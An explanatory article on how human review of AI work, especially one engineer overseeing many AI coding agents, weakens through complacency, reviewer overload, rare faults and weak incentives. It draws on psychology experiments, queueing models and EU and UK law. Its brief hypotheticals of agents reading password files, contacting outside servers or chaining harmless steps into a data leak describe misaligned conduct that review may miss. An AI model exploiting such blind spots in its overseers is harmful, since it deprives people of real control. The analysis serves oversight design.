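# Human review as a safety checkpoint, and how it weakens when one person oversees many AI systems

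## What a human review checkpoint is and what it is meant to catch

In human review, a person checks an automated system's work before it takes effect. Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) rely on it in hiring, lending, medicine and software development, and the European Union and the United Kingdom have written versions of it into law. The practice assumes that a competent reviewer will notice when the system is wrong. Psychologists had reasons to doubt this long before current AI existed, and the doubt matters more when one person reviews many systems at once.

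A software engineer might have six AI coding agents running at once. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task, using tools such as a code editor or a browser, with little or no direction along the way. One of her agents is upgrading a payment library, another is looking for a bug in the login page, and the rest are making small fixes from a backlog. When an agent finishes, it opens a pull request, which is a proposed code change that someone must review before it joins ("merges into") the main version. She reads the change, perhaps runs it, and approves it or sends it back. The example is invented but probably not unusual. Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, describes meeting engineers around San Francisco who compared their new work to being promoted into management, because they now supervised dozens of agents. This evidence is anecdotal, but reviewer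 load (the number of items or systems one reviewer must cover in a given time) rises with every agent she adds.

A checkpoint is a point at which work stops until someone has reviewed it. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, AI agents cannot proceed past the checkpoint until a person approves, whereas in a human-on-the-loop arrangement they merge their own changes while a person watches a feed of their activity and may intervene. A sign-off is an approval recorded under the reviewer's name, for which the reviewer is accountable. A silent approval is one given without any written comment, so an outsider cannot tell whether the reviewer read the change closely and found nothing or never opened it.

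### Actions, finished work and deployment

"A human reviews it" can refer to quite different checkpoints, and they stop different things.

Action approval happens while the agent is still working. Before it deletes a database table or emails a customer, for example, the agent has to wait for a person to approve the action. This can prevent irreversible harm. But the reviewer sees one command and not the plan it belongs to, and a series of steps that each look harmless can add up to a leak of customer data. A single task may also involve hundreds of actions, so companies tend to require approval only for the dangerous ones, and somebody has to decide beforehand what counts as dangerous. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commission's Office (ICO), takes a broadly similar approach. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO noted in October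 2026 that agents can act without human sign-off at each step, and said that it expects approval thresholds to be proportionate to what an agent could do with personal data.

Reviewing finished work, such as a pull request, gives the reviewer a better view of whether the change does its job and lets her keep a faulty change out of the main version. But she cannot undo what the agent did while producing it. If the agent read a password file or sent a query to an outside server, the review comes too late to prevent that, and the pull request may not show that it happened. Omissions, such as a test the agent never wrote, are also hard to see in a proposed change.

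Deployment sign-off covers a whole system just before it goes into service, such as the payment software that the six agents helped to build or a model that will sort job applications. The reviewer looks at test results and known faults and can refuse release, but cannot examine outputs the system has not yet produced. For example, a sorting model approved in March may wrongly reject an applicant in June. One proposal would require a domain expert who does not depend on AI to sign off at this stage.

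### What an approval record can hide

A company may want a human review checkpoint to catch errors, to assign responsibility, or to satisfy a contract, auditor or law that requires evidence of review. If a change breaks a payment page, for example, the company can identify the person who approved it. A record of approvals can be enough for responsibility and compliance, but catching errors depends on someone noticing them, and the record shows very little about whether anyone did.

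Suppose an engineer reviews 200 pull requests in a month, and 10 of them contain a fault that the review should catch. The defect rate, which is the share of reviewed items with such a fault, is 5 per cent. If she catches 6 of the 10, her hit rate, which is the share of faulty items she catches, is 60 per cent. For N items with a defect rate d, a reviewer who has a hit rate h and never rejects sound work sends back N × d × h items and lets N × d × (1 − h) faulty ones through. In this example, she sends back 6 and lets 4 through.

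Now take a colleague whose agents produce 30 faulty changes in 200. He reads hastily and catches only a fifth of them, so he also sends back 6. Both records show 194 approvals and 6 rejections, but he has merged 24 faulty changes and she has merged 4. The record gives only the product of d and h, so separating them requires an independent count of the faults. A rising approval rate is ambiguous for the same reason, since the agents may have improved or the reviewer may have stopped reading.

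The ICO has found something similar in recruitment. A case study in its *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring tool that scores each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. Although a person clicks to reject each candidate, the ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated. It says it often saw evidence of this habit among real employers, most of whom believed that their tools only supported human decisions. The habit is probably also hard to correct, because employers don't find out when they have rejected a good candidate without a proper look.

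### Names for the ways attention fails

Psychologists distinguish several ways in which a conscientious person comes to miss faults.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its risk of failure warrants, typically because the system has been reliable and the reviewer is busy with other tasks. For example, an engineer who has reviewed forty sound pull requests from one agent might skim the forty-first while answering another agent's question.

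Automation bias is following an automated suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself, even when the suggestion is wrong. For example, an AI agent attributes a crash to a slow network, and the reviewer approves its fix without opening the log, where she would have seen that the disk was full.

The vigilance decrement is the tendency of people watching for rare events to get worse at detecting them over time. For example, a reviewer might spot a suspicious line in an activity feed in the first ten minutes of a shift but miss a similar line an hour later.

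Complacency and bias overlap, and some researchers would treat them as one concept, but they cause different failures at a checkpoint. A complacent reviewer does not look, while a biased one may spend some time looking at whatever the machine has pointed to. The vigilance decrement requires only a long wait with little happening, and can occur even if the reviewer does not trust the machine.

### Bainbridge's ironies

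*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is the classic explanation of why such lapses come from the job itself and not just from carelessness. It concerns the control of industrial processes, with examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argued that designers tend to see the human operator as unreliable and so automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, and must also monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

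Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm can replace the human monitor, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators will not monitor a system well if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can "write down numbers without noticing what they are". Similarly, a reviewer who approves an action without comment may not have noticed what they were approving.

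The company installed the automation because it does the job better than the operator, then asked the operator to check it. A person cannot follow a fast computer's decisions in real time, and can only judge at a higher level whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge saw no basis for the human to overrule those decisions if human judgement was not adequate to make them in the first place.

Taking over requires skills that people get no chance to practise under automation. Manual skill and the ability to retrieve knowledge both deteriorate without use, a loss called deskilling, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Operators also need a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to build one, but a monitor who must act at once does not have that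 time. When a monitor takes over, something has probably already gone wrong and the task needs more skill than usual. She suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which revisits her argument four decades later, applies the same point to review, warning that unskilled monitors would not know what they were looking at or what to look for. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

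Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to code review. She reasoned from earlier studies and ran no experiment, and she was writing about processes that keep running while the operator checks them. An engineer can spend an hour on a pull request and run the code before merging it, so the impossibility of checking in real time does not limit her in the same way. The half-hour limit concerns watching a quiet display, which is closer to on-the-loop supervision than to reading a change. Bainbridge's other points fit rather well. A long run of good work gives the engineer a reason to check less, and if she no longer writes the payment code, she gradually loses the knowledge she would need to see that a change to it is wrong.

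### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a requirement for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. In the consolidated version of July 2026, the European Commission's *Article 14* obliges providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people whom a deployer (the organisation using the system) assigns to oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

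- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

The Act calls the tendency in the second item "automation bias", though its wording is broad enough to include complacency. Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of this tendency, but it does not require anyone to measure whether overseers actually over-rely on the system. It also does not generally require a checkpoint. A person who watches a running system and can stop it may satisfy the list, so human-on-the-loop supervision is lawful where it is proportionate to the risk.

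Remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by camera, is the exception. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to the Act's recital, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the rule exists because an incorrect match has significant consequences. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, even though a false match in those areas can seriously harm a person. Separate verification matters because two people catch more errors when their misses are independent. If each catches 60 per cent of false matches, only 16 per cent then get past both. That share rises towards 40 per cent when both rely on the same similarity score, because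 their misses overlap.

Hallsworth objects that the Act does not address whether overseers will have the skills, attention or motivation for the task. This goes too far on skills, because Article 26(2) requires deployers to choose overseers with competence, training and authority. One unofficial guide, *EU AI Act human oversight*, interprets competence as requiring a domain expert rather than whoever is available. He has a point about attention, because neither article limits reviewer load. The effect of these requirements will depend largely on how authorities test compliance, since both of the engineers with 194 approvals would pass a simple checklist. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from such checklists to costly empirical evaluations of whether oversight works.

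These requirements do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates. Stand-alone systems in the fields listed in Annex III, including biometrics, employment, education and migration, must comply from 2 December 2027, and AI embedded in products under EU safety law from 2 August 2028. Writing software is not itself an Annex III field, so Article 14 will not usually cover the engineer and her pull requests.

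### The UK test for meaningful review

UK law comes at the matter from the other side, by asking when a decision about a person counts as automated. Under the UK's version of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making) says that for involvement to be meaningful the reviewer should:

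- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

Reviewers should apply these criteria to every decision about a person before it takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions they skip have no human involvement. Designing the system does not count as review either, because it happens long before anyone decides a real case. By the same reasoning, a deployment sign-off would not replace review of individual decisions.

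An organisation that fails the test has not necessarily broken the law. It may take solely automated decisions, within some restrictions, if it adopts the safeguards in *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. These include telling people about the decision and letting them contest it or obtain human intervention. The guidance is also a draft. Consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the statutory code that will follow is not expected to take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of Practice*. In November 2026 the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* still listed the guidance as forthcoming.

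The ICO's five criteria cover how a reviewer works but set no minimum rate for catching errors, so someone who weighs every case carefully and still misses half the errors would meet them all. In its audit advice, *Human review*, the ICO comes closer to measuring results. It tells organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and to log each time a reviewer overrides the AI, with reasons. It also lists, as an option, "mystery shopping" exercises, in which the organisation deliberately supplies misleading information to test whether the reviewer's input is meaningful.

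## What theory predicts when one person reviews many systems

The ICO gives no number in its advice on manageable caseloads. Robotics researchers looked for such a number in the early 2000s because they wanted one operator to run several robots at once. Their formula shows how quickly a reviewer runs out of time. Queueing theory, signal detection theory and a model from economics help predict how she responds.

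### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of automated systems one person can supervise without leaving any of them waiting. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it going properly again. Each robot therefore takes up a fraction of the operator's time equal to interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time), and fan-out is the inverse of that fraction:

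fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

For the engineer with her coding agents, neglect time is how long an agent works alone, and interaction time is how long she takes to review the result. If an agent runs for 20 minutes and needs 4 minutes of review, she can supervise 20/4 + 1 = 6 agents, because six 4-minute reviews fill the 24 minutes that each agent takes to work and be reviewed. If careful review takes 10 minutes, she can supervise only 3. If she runs ten agents anyway and lets none of them wait, she has about 2.2 minutes for each review (from 20/x + 1 = 10). The formula doesn't measure whether anyone can find a fault in that time.

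Agents that run for longer do not necessarily let one person oversee more of them. An agent that works alone for 40 minutes will probably produce a larger change, and if the review time also doubles, to 8 minutes, fan-out is still 6. Olsen and Goodrich made a similar point about a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. The robot might run unattended for a long time, but writing the instructions could take more effort than the operator saves.

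In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested a variant of the formula by having people steer simulated robots through mazes. The variant divides the time a robot stays usefully active after a command by the interaction time. All the robots had the same controls, but some stopped at every obstacle while the most capable planned a route around nearby obstacles. In one test, average fan-out rose from 1.5 with the simplest robots to 5.1 with the most capable. The interaction effort per robot, calculated from the formula, stayed about the same, as the formula predicts when the controls do not change.

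Other results from these experiments suggest that the estimate of 6 agents is too high. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by leaving a robot alone until it got stuck. People left robots alone for less time than that, partly because they did not trust the robots and stepped in early. Interaction also includes choosing which robot to attend to next and remembering what it was doing, and both should take longer with more robots. When Olsen and Wood sped up one type of robot, so that people could keep fewer of them going, the effort per robot fell by more than a quarter. The engineer's 4 minutes would probably also grow as she adds agents.

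Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that vehicles spend waiting for the operator:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because she has not noticed that it needs attention. Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people supervise four simulated drones each, with one of four levels of automated support. Waits for a busy operator averaged 35 seconds, while waits because the operator had not noticed averaged 264 seconds. Including both kinds of wait cut the predicted number of drones one operator could handle by 36 to 67 per cent. The 36 per cent cut came with the most automated version, in which the software armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

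These percentages are rough because there were only three people at each level, but cuts of that size would reduce the engineer's six agents to between two and four. She has one advantage over the drone operators. A coding agent can notify her when it finishes, though this doesn't help with an agent that is still working on the wrong problem.

### Why delay grows steeply near full load

An engineer who supervises six agents under the original formula has no spare time. The arrangement works only if the agents finish one after another, each just as she becomes free. In practice, several will sometimes finish at the same time.

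The simplest textbook queue shows what follows. Changes arrive at random for a single reviewer, and review times vary randomly around an average. If she is busy for a fraction u of her time, the average wait before a review starts is the average review time × u / (1 − u). For 4-minute reviews this gives:

| Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 minutes |
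| 70% | 9 minutes |
| 80% | 16 minutes |
| 90% | 36 minutes |
| 95% | 76 minutes |

The wait grows so steeply because a reviewer clears backlogs in her idle time. If she is busy 50 per cent of the time, she has 30 minutes in every hour to catch up after a cluster of arrivals, but at 95 per cent she has only 3. People may also work worse near full load. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators who were busy more than 70 per cent of the time performed significantly worse, and a simulation by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo suggested that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

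Uneven review times make the wait longer. If every review takes exactly 4 minutes and the reviewer is busy 90 per cent of the time, the average wait is 18 minutes. If nine reviews in ten take 2 minutes and the tenth takes 22, the average review still takes 4 minutes, but the average wait is almost an hour.

This formula describes an open-ended stream of work, such as a queue that a whole team's agents feed. With a fixed number of agents, the queue cannot grow forever, because an agent waiting for review starts nothing new. If run times vary randomly around 20 minutes and review times around 4 minutes, an agent waits about 6 minutes on average when there are six agents and about 17 minutes when there are ten. With ten agents, about four are idle at any moment.

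The engineer could run fewer agents or ask a colleague to take some of the reviews. She could also cut each review from 4 minutes to 2, which would reduce the wait with ten agents from 17 minutes to about 3.5, and she can do this without asking anyone. Her manager will see the shorter delay the same day, while any extra faults she misses may take months to appear.

A finished pull request, unlike a drone in flight, can usually wait for her attention. Deadlines and the expense of idle agents push her to look more briefly, so a company can remove much of that pressure by accepting some idle time.

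When agents can hand work to other agents, the reviewer no longer controls how much arrives in her queue. At 4 minutes each, she can review 15 changes an hour. If 20 arrive, the backlog grows by 5 an hour, and after eight hours 40 changes are waiting, which is 2 hours and 40 minutes of work. The average wait keeps growing, and only less work or less review per item can stop it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, include "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" in their analytical framework as a failure of such systems, but do not estimate how often it happens. Agents may also build on one another's unreviewed work, so a fault may have spread to other changes in the queue by the time the reviewer reaches it.

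### How rare faults move a reviewer towards approval

A reviewer with plenty of time may still catch fewer faults as agents improve. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence, explains why. Each change gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is. Faulty changes look more suspicious on average, but some sound changes look worse than some faulty ones. She picks a threshold and sends back any change that looks more suspicious than that. Her sensitivity is how well she can tell faulty changes from sound ones, regardless of where she sets the threshold.

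The best threshold depends on how common faults are. If the defect rate is p, she minimises the expected cost by sending a change back when the evidence favours a fault by more than

(1 − p) / p × (cost of a needless rejection / cost of a missed fault)

When half of all changes are faulty and missing a fault is as harmful as rejecting sound work, a reviewer should reject a change whenever the evidence is more likely if the change is faulty than if it is sound. When only 1 per cent are faulty, the evidence must be more than 99 times as likely, so a line of code that barely justified rejection before now falls well short. The threshold would return to its earlier level only if a missed fault were 99 times as harmful as a needless rejection.

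The table compares three reviewers of 1,000 changes, 10 of which contain a serious fault. The first approves everything, the second has a hit rate of 40 per cent, and the third has a hit rate of 80 per cent. The second and third are assumed to be equally sensitive, with faulty changes appearing on average two standard deviations more suspicious than sound ones, so only their thresholds differ.

| | Approves everything | Hit rate 40% | Hit rate 80% |
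|---|---|---|---|
| Faults caught | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Faults merged | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Sound changes sent back | 0 | 12 | 122 |
| Correct decisions | 99.0% | 98.2% | 87.6% |

The reviewer who approves everything makes the largest share of correct decisions, so a company that judged reviewers by that share would reward one who never looked at the changes. Raising the hit rate from 40 per cent to 80 per cent catches 4 more faults and sends back 110 more sound changes. If each needless rejection wastes half an hour, catching each extra fault takes about 14 hours. That is worthwhile if the fault would have charged thousands of customers twice. But the reviewer has to deal with the needless rejections herself, and most of the people she sends work back to will be right to complain.

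A falling hit rate can also mean that the reviewer has become less sensitive, for example because she now spends 2 minutes on a change instead of 10. The number of sound changes she sends back helps distinguish lower sensitivity from a higher threshold. If she has only raised her threshold, that number falls along with the hit rate, as it does in the table. If her sensitivity has dropped, the hit rate falls without a matching fall in that number.

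These hit rates are illustrative, and real ones vary with the task. Signal detection theory fits code review only loosely, because a reviewer searches through many lines instead of forming a single impression, and a missing test may give her no impression at all. The theory is more useful for predicting the direction of the change than its size.

### When checking less is the right choice

Looking less often can be a sensible response to better agents, just as rejecting less can. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki's *Attention and complacency* (2000) raises this objection to research on complacency. An operator with several instruments cannot watch them all at once. How often she should look at each one depends on how it behaves and how serious a missed fault would be, so she may rarely need to look at a very reliable one. Even with the best strategy, she will sometimes be looking elsewhere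 when that instrument fails. A missed fault therefore does not prove complacency unless a researcher also shows that the operator looked less often than the best strategy required.

Suppose a 2-minute skim catches 40 per cent of faults and a 10-minute review catches 80 per cent. If there is a fault, the extra 8 minutes raise the chance of catching it by 40 percentage points. At a defect rate of 5 per cent, the engineer spends 400 extra minutes, or just under 7 hours, for each additional fault she catches. At 1 per cent, she spends 2,000 extra minutes, or about 33 hours. If a missed fault takes 20 hours to repair, careful review is worthwhile at 5 per cent but not at 1 per cent. Whether an engineer who skims and misses a fault was complacent therefore depends on the defect rate.

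To tell whether a reviewer is complacent or saving effort sensibly, a company can compare how much she checked with how much she should have checked. It must set that standard before anyone knows whether she missed something, using the defect rate, the harm a missed fault would do and the time a check takes. To measure her checking, it needs a log of which files she opened, for how long, and whether she ran the code. The company could also change the conditions and see whether she responds. A reviewer who is saving effort sensibly should slow down for payment code and when a new version of an agent starts making more mistakes, while a complacent one would keep skimming.

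People can still disagree about the standard. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and compared it with data from earlier experiments. Participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored less efficiently than the others, but they improved over time, which the paper describes as inconsistent with complacency. The automation's reliability did not change the best strategy in this model, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reliable systems should be checked less often. The best strategy evidently depends on how the modeller sets up the task and its costs.

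A reviewer also needs to know the defect rate, but she can underestimate it because she doesn't see the faults she misses. If she catches 4 faults in 1,000 changes when there were 10, she may conclude that the rate is 0.4 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Careful review then seems to take 83 hours per additional fault instead of 33. She skims more and catches fewer faults, which makes the agents look even better. A fault that surfaces later can correct her estimate if someone traces it back to the change she approved. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models workers who misjudge an AI system in this general way, and examines how their errors affect whether a more capable system improves joint results.

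### Why paying for vigilance gets more expensive

The reviewer spends her time checking, but the company suffers most of the loss from missed errors. The calculations so far have treated both as falling on one person. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on how this split affects incentives. They find that as AI errors become rarer, a company has to pay more to get people to keep looking for them, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox.

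Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general result and treat Bastani and Cachon's as a special case of it. Their model assumes that:

- the AI system makes an error with probability p, and the worker knows p;
- the worker chooses how much effort to make, and more effort costs her more but catches more errors, with diminishing returns;
- the employer cannot observe her effort and pays her according to whether the final outputs are correct;
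- she cares only about her pay and her effort, and her pay cannot fall below zero;
- all tasks are alike.

If the AI system makes errors in a share p of its outputs and the reviewer corrects a share q of those errors, the share of outputs that end up correct is 1 − p(1 − q). Effort raises q, but this changes the result only when the AI system has made an error, so her effort affects her pay less as errors become rarer. Yin and colleagues show that if pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs and the reviewer is risk-neutral, the expected payment needed to motivate her effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p.

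For example, suppose that checking a change takes effort that the engineer values at £2 and catches 80 per cent of faults, while not checking catches none. The company pays her a bonus for each change that turns out correct. If a proportion p of changes are faulty, checking raises her chance of the bonus by 0.8p, so the bonus must be at least £2 / (0.8p) to make checking worthwhile for her. That is £25 when 10 per cent of changes are faulty, £250 at 1 per cent and £2,500 at 0.1 per cent. If a missed fault costs the company £10,000, then at 1 per cent checking saves an average of £80 per change for £2 of effort, so it is worth doing. But the company would have to pay the £250 bonus on nearly every change, including the 99 per cent that were correct before she looked, so it does better to give up on checking. Wharton lists this among the rational responses, along with delaying the adoption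 of better AI and choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

Yin and colleagues prove that the expected payment must still grow without limit under any bonus scheme, however elaborate, that is based only on the accuracy of the outputs, including one that spot-checks a random sample, though the minimum growth rate they prove is lower. They propose planting known errors and paying reviewers for catching those, because the employer then controls how often an error appears.

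The model depends heavily on the assumption that pay cannot fall below zero. If the company could fine the engineer £250 for each fault she missed, she would have the same reason to check, and fixed pay of £2.50 per change would cover her effort and expected fines. Employers can rarely impose such fines, but the threat of being dismissed, or of having her name on the sign-off for a disaster, has a similar effect. Wharton claims that professional norms alone are not enough to sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but offers no measurements to support this. The model probably fits people paid per item to label data, the main example Yin and colleagues use, better than it fits a salaried engineer who will have to repair the payment system herself.

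Another strong assumption is that the tasks are identical. If the engineer knows that her agents handle small fixes well and library upgrades badly, she can concentrate on the upgrades, where faults are common enough to justify the effort. Wharton therefore recommends systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon adds that anything that makes inspection faster or easier will improve results. In the example, a tool that halved the effort of checking would also halve the bonus.

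### What data can test, and where the assumptions fail

Researchers can test the queueing argument with ordinary review logs. If long queues shorten reviews, the same reviewer should spend less time on changes of similar size and risk when more changes are waiting. Comparing busy reviewers with idle ones would not settle the question, because the busy ones may receive easier work. Logs can also show whether waits rise steeply near full load, but not whether shorter reviews miss more defects. Testing that requires changes with known defects. Researchers could also use such changes to test the prediction from signal detection theory, by varying the defect rate and recording how often reviewers catch defects and how often they reject sound changes.

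Early experiments support some of the economic reasoning. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026) found that participants made less effort when the AI system was confident, but also gave its predictions too little weight, so they were not simply deferring to it. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports an image-classification experiment with 180 participants in which dynamic incentives reduced over-reliance on AI and improved joint performance, while static ones encouraged people to game the scheme. Neither experiment shows how a salaried reviewer behaves after her agents have done good work for months.

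The fan-out formula fits AI agents worst where it relies on averages. Cummings and Mitchell assumed similar vehicles with independent tasks, but an engineer might approve a typo fix in a minute and need an afternoon to review a new payment library. Five reviews of 1 minute and one of 19 also average 4 minutes, so the formula still gives six agents. But while she spends 19 minutes on the difficult change, most of the other agents will finish and wait, so she will feel the most pressure to hurry during the review that needs the most time.

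Fan-out also assumes that someone can tell when an agent needs attention. Olsen and Goodrich knew this could fail even for simple robots, which might appear to make rapid progress towards a target while heading into a dead end. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found a similar pattern in 95 failed runs of multi-agent AI systems. The original fault typically occurred 18 per cent of the way through a run, and the median gap before a visible symptom was 67 per cent of the run's length. These figures are provisional because an AI model annotated the runs, and they do not show how often agents fail because the sample contains no successful runs. If they held for a 20-minute coding run with evenly spaced steps, the agent would go wrong in the fourth minute and show no sign of it for about 13 more. During that time the engineer would have no reason to step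 in, and other agents might already be using the result.

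## Laboratory experiments on monitoring automation

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides when the automation will fail and can count every fault a person misses, whereas a software company can't count the faults a reviewer missed until they cause trouble. Psychologists have run such experiments since at least the 1980s, mostly with pilots, plant operators and radiologists in mind. The results are relevant to several of the predictions above, including that people miss more faults when faults are rare and when they have other work to attend to.

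### Gauges that a computer watches

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested 40 people in two experiments with a simple flight simulation. Their paper, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, presented the results as the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, describes what appears to be the first of these experiments in more detail.

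The 24 adults in that experiment had three tasks on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a drifting symbol in the centre of a window, switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at a set level, and monitored four gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, the pointer on one of the gauges moved away from its normal position. Usually a computer detected the fault, lit a red warning light and corrected it within four seconds. When the computer failed to detect the fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to see the problem and press the right key. If the participant missed it too, the fault corrected itself. Participants saw the pointer respond when they caught a fault, but got no similar signal when they missed one. The engineer with her coding agents is in a similar position when she misses a fault and it gets into the main version.

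In the constant-reliability condition, the computer caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block (87.5 per cent) for half of the participants and 9 (56 per cent) for the other half. In the variable-reliability condition, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. All participants completed four 30-minute sessions, and the computer caught no faults in the last 20 minutes of the final session.

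The two conditions did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. After that, people whose automation varied in reliability caught significantly more of the computer's failures in every block. Their hit rate rose above 80 per cent after the fourth block, while the rate in the constant condition stayed low. When the computer stopped working completely, people in the constant condition improved but never caught up with the variable group. Both groups had detected faults well when they did the whole task by hand, so the constant group was not less able. The variable group's higher accuracy did not come from responding more slowly.

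Parasuraman and his co-workers had predicted this, drawing on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, according to which people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and strengthen that view each time the device behaves the same way. Automation that keeps changing prevents such a view from settling.

More surprisingly, people in the constant condition did no better with the 56 per cent computer than with the 87.5 per cent one. They still missed the failures of a machine that was wrong 7 times in 16, which suggests that steady behaviour can be enough to cause complacency, although the usual explanation is that the machine is nearly always right. I would not put much weight on the lack of a difference, though.

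The 24 participants were divided between the conditions, so each of these subgroups probably had about six members, too few to rule out a fairly large effect. Both computers were also much less reliable than a good coding agent. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could limit performance after a total failure even when automation was at least 99 per cent reliable, but did not test this.

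### What other tasks do to monitoring

The 1993 paper also reports that participants who had only the gauges to watch detected the computer's failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the computer's reliability was constant or variable. If the first experiment had 24 participants, this result came from the remaining 16.

This comparison is why the work matters to someone reviewing many AI agents. A person can easily see a pointer in the wrong place when watching it is her only task, but she starts to miss it when she also has to operate a joystick and manage fuel tanks. Likewise, an engineer supervising one agent might easily spot a fault in its pull request, but might miss the same fault when five other agents compete for her attention.

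Participants supervised one automated system while doing two manual tasks, so the comparison with overseeing many AI agents is imperfect. The experiments show that competing work can produce complacency, but they don't measure how much worse it gets with each additional agent. The joystick task also needed constant attention, whereas finished pull requests can wait for review.

The result may also explain why an earlier experiment did not find complacency. *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1989) compared people who monitored simulated air traffic with and without help from a computer. Monitoring was their main job, so less competed for their attention.

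The experimenters told participants in the flight simulation to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks because the computer would handle the gauges, though they also warned that it was not completely reliable and that participants had to supervise it. Moray and Inagaki object that a miss proves complacency only if the person looked less often than she should have, and their objection applies here because participants may have been following instructions. But the instructions alone cannot explain why participants with constant automation missed more, since people in both conditions received the same ones.

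The navy report includes another experiment, in which the computer took over one of the three tasks completely for ten minutes at a time. It occasionally performed the task slightly wrong, and participants had to remember these deviations and report them afterwards. They reported 50 per cent of the deviations in the joystick task, 40 per cent in the gauge task and only 25 per cent in the more complicated fuel task. There were only six people for each task, and some may have noticed deviations that they later forgot. Still, the lower rate in the fuel task is a little worrying for anyone who delegates complicated work and keeps the simple work.

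In that experiment, people generally performed better on their remaining tasks when the computer took one over, although the advantage shrank with practice. They also showed no lasting loss of performance when they took the task back. Ten minutes is far too short to test deskilling, but the result is evidence against the idea that any period of automation leaves people worse at the job.

Experiments with several vehicles come closer to the engineer's situation. In Cummings and Mitchell's study, drones spent more time waiting for instructions because operators had not noticed them than because operators were busy. This fits the gauge experiments, although operators there had to notice faults.

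*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (2024) suggests that a heavy workload may also lead operators to pay less attention to how well the automation is doing and rely on their existing opinion of it. An engineer overseeing ten agents might then take longer to notice that a new version makes more mistakes. This is a conjecture, because participants in that study had only one task.

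### Experts, training and teams

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research that followed. They concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent automation bias. This bias leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the automation did not point it out, and commission errors, in which she follows wrong advice.

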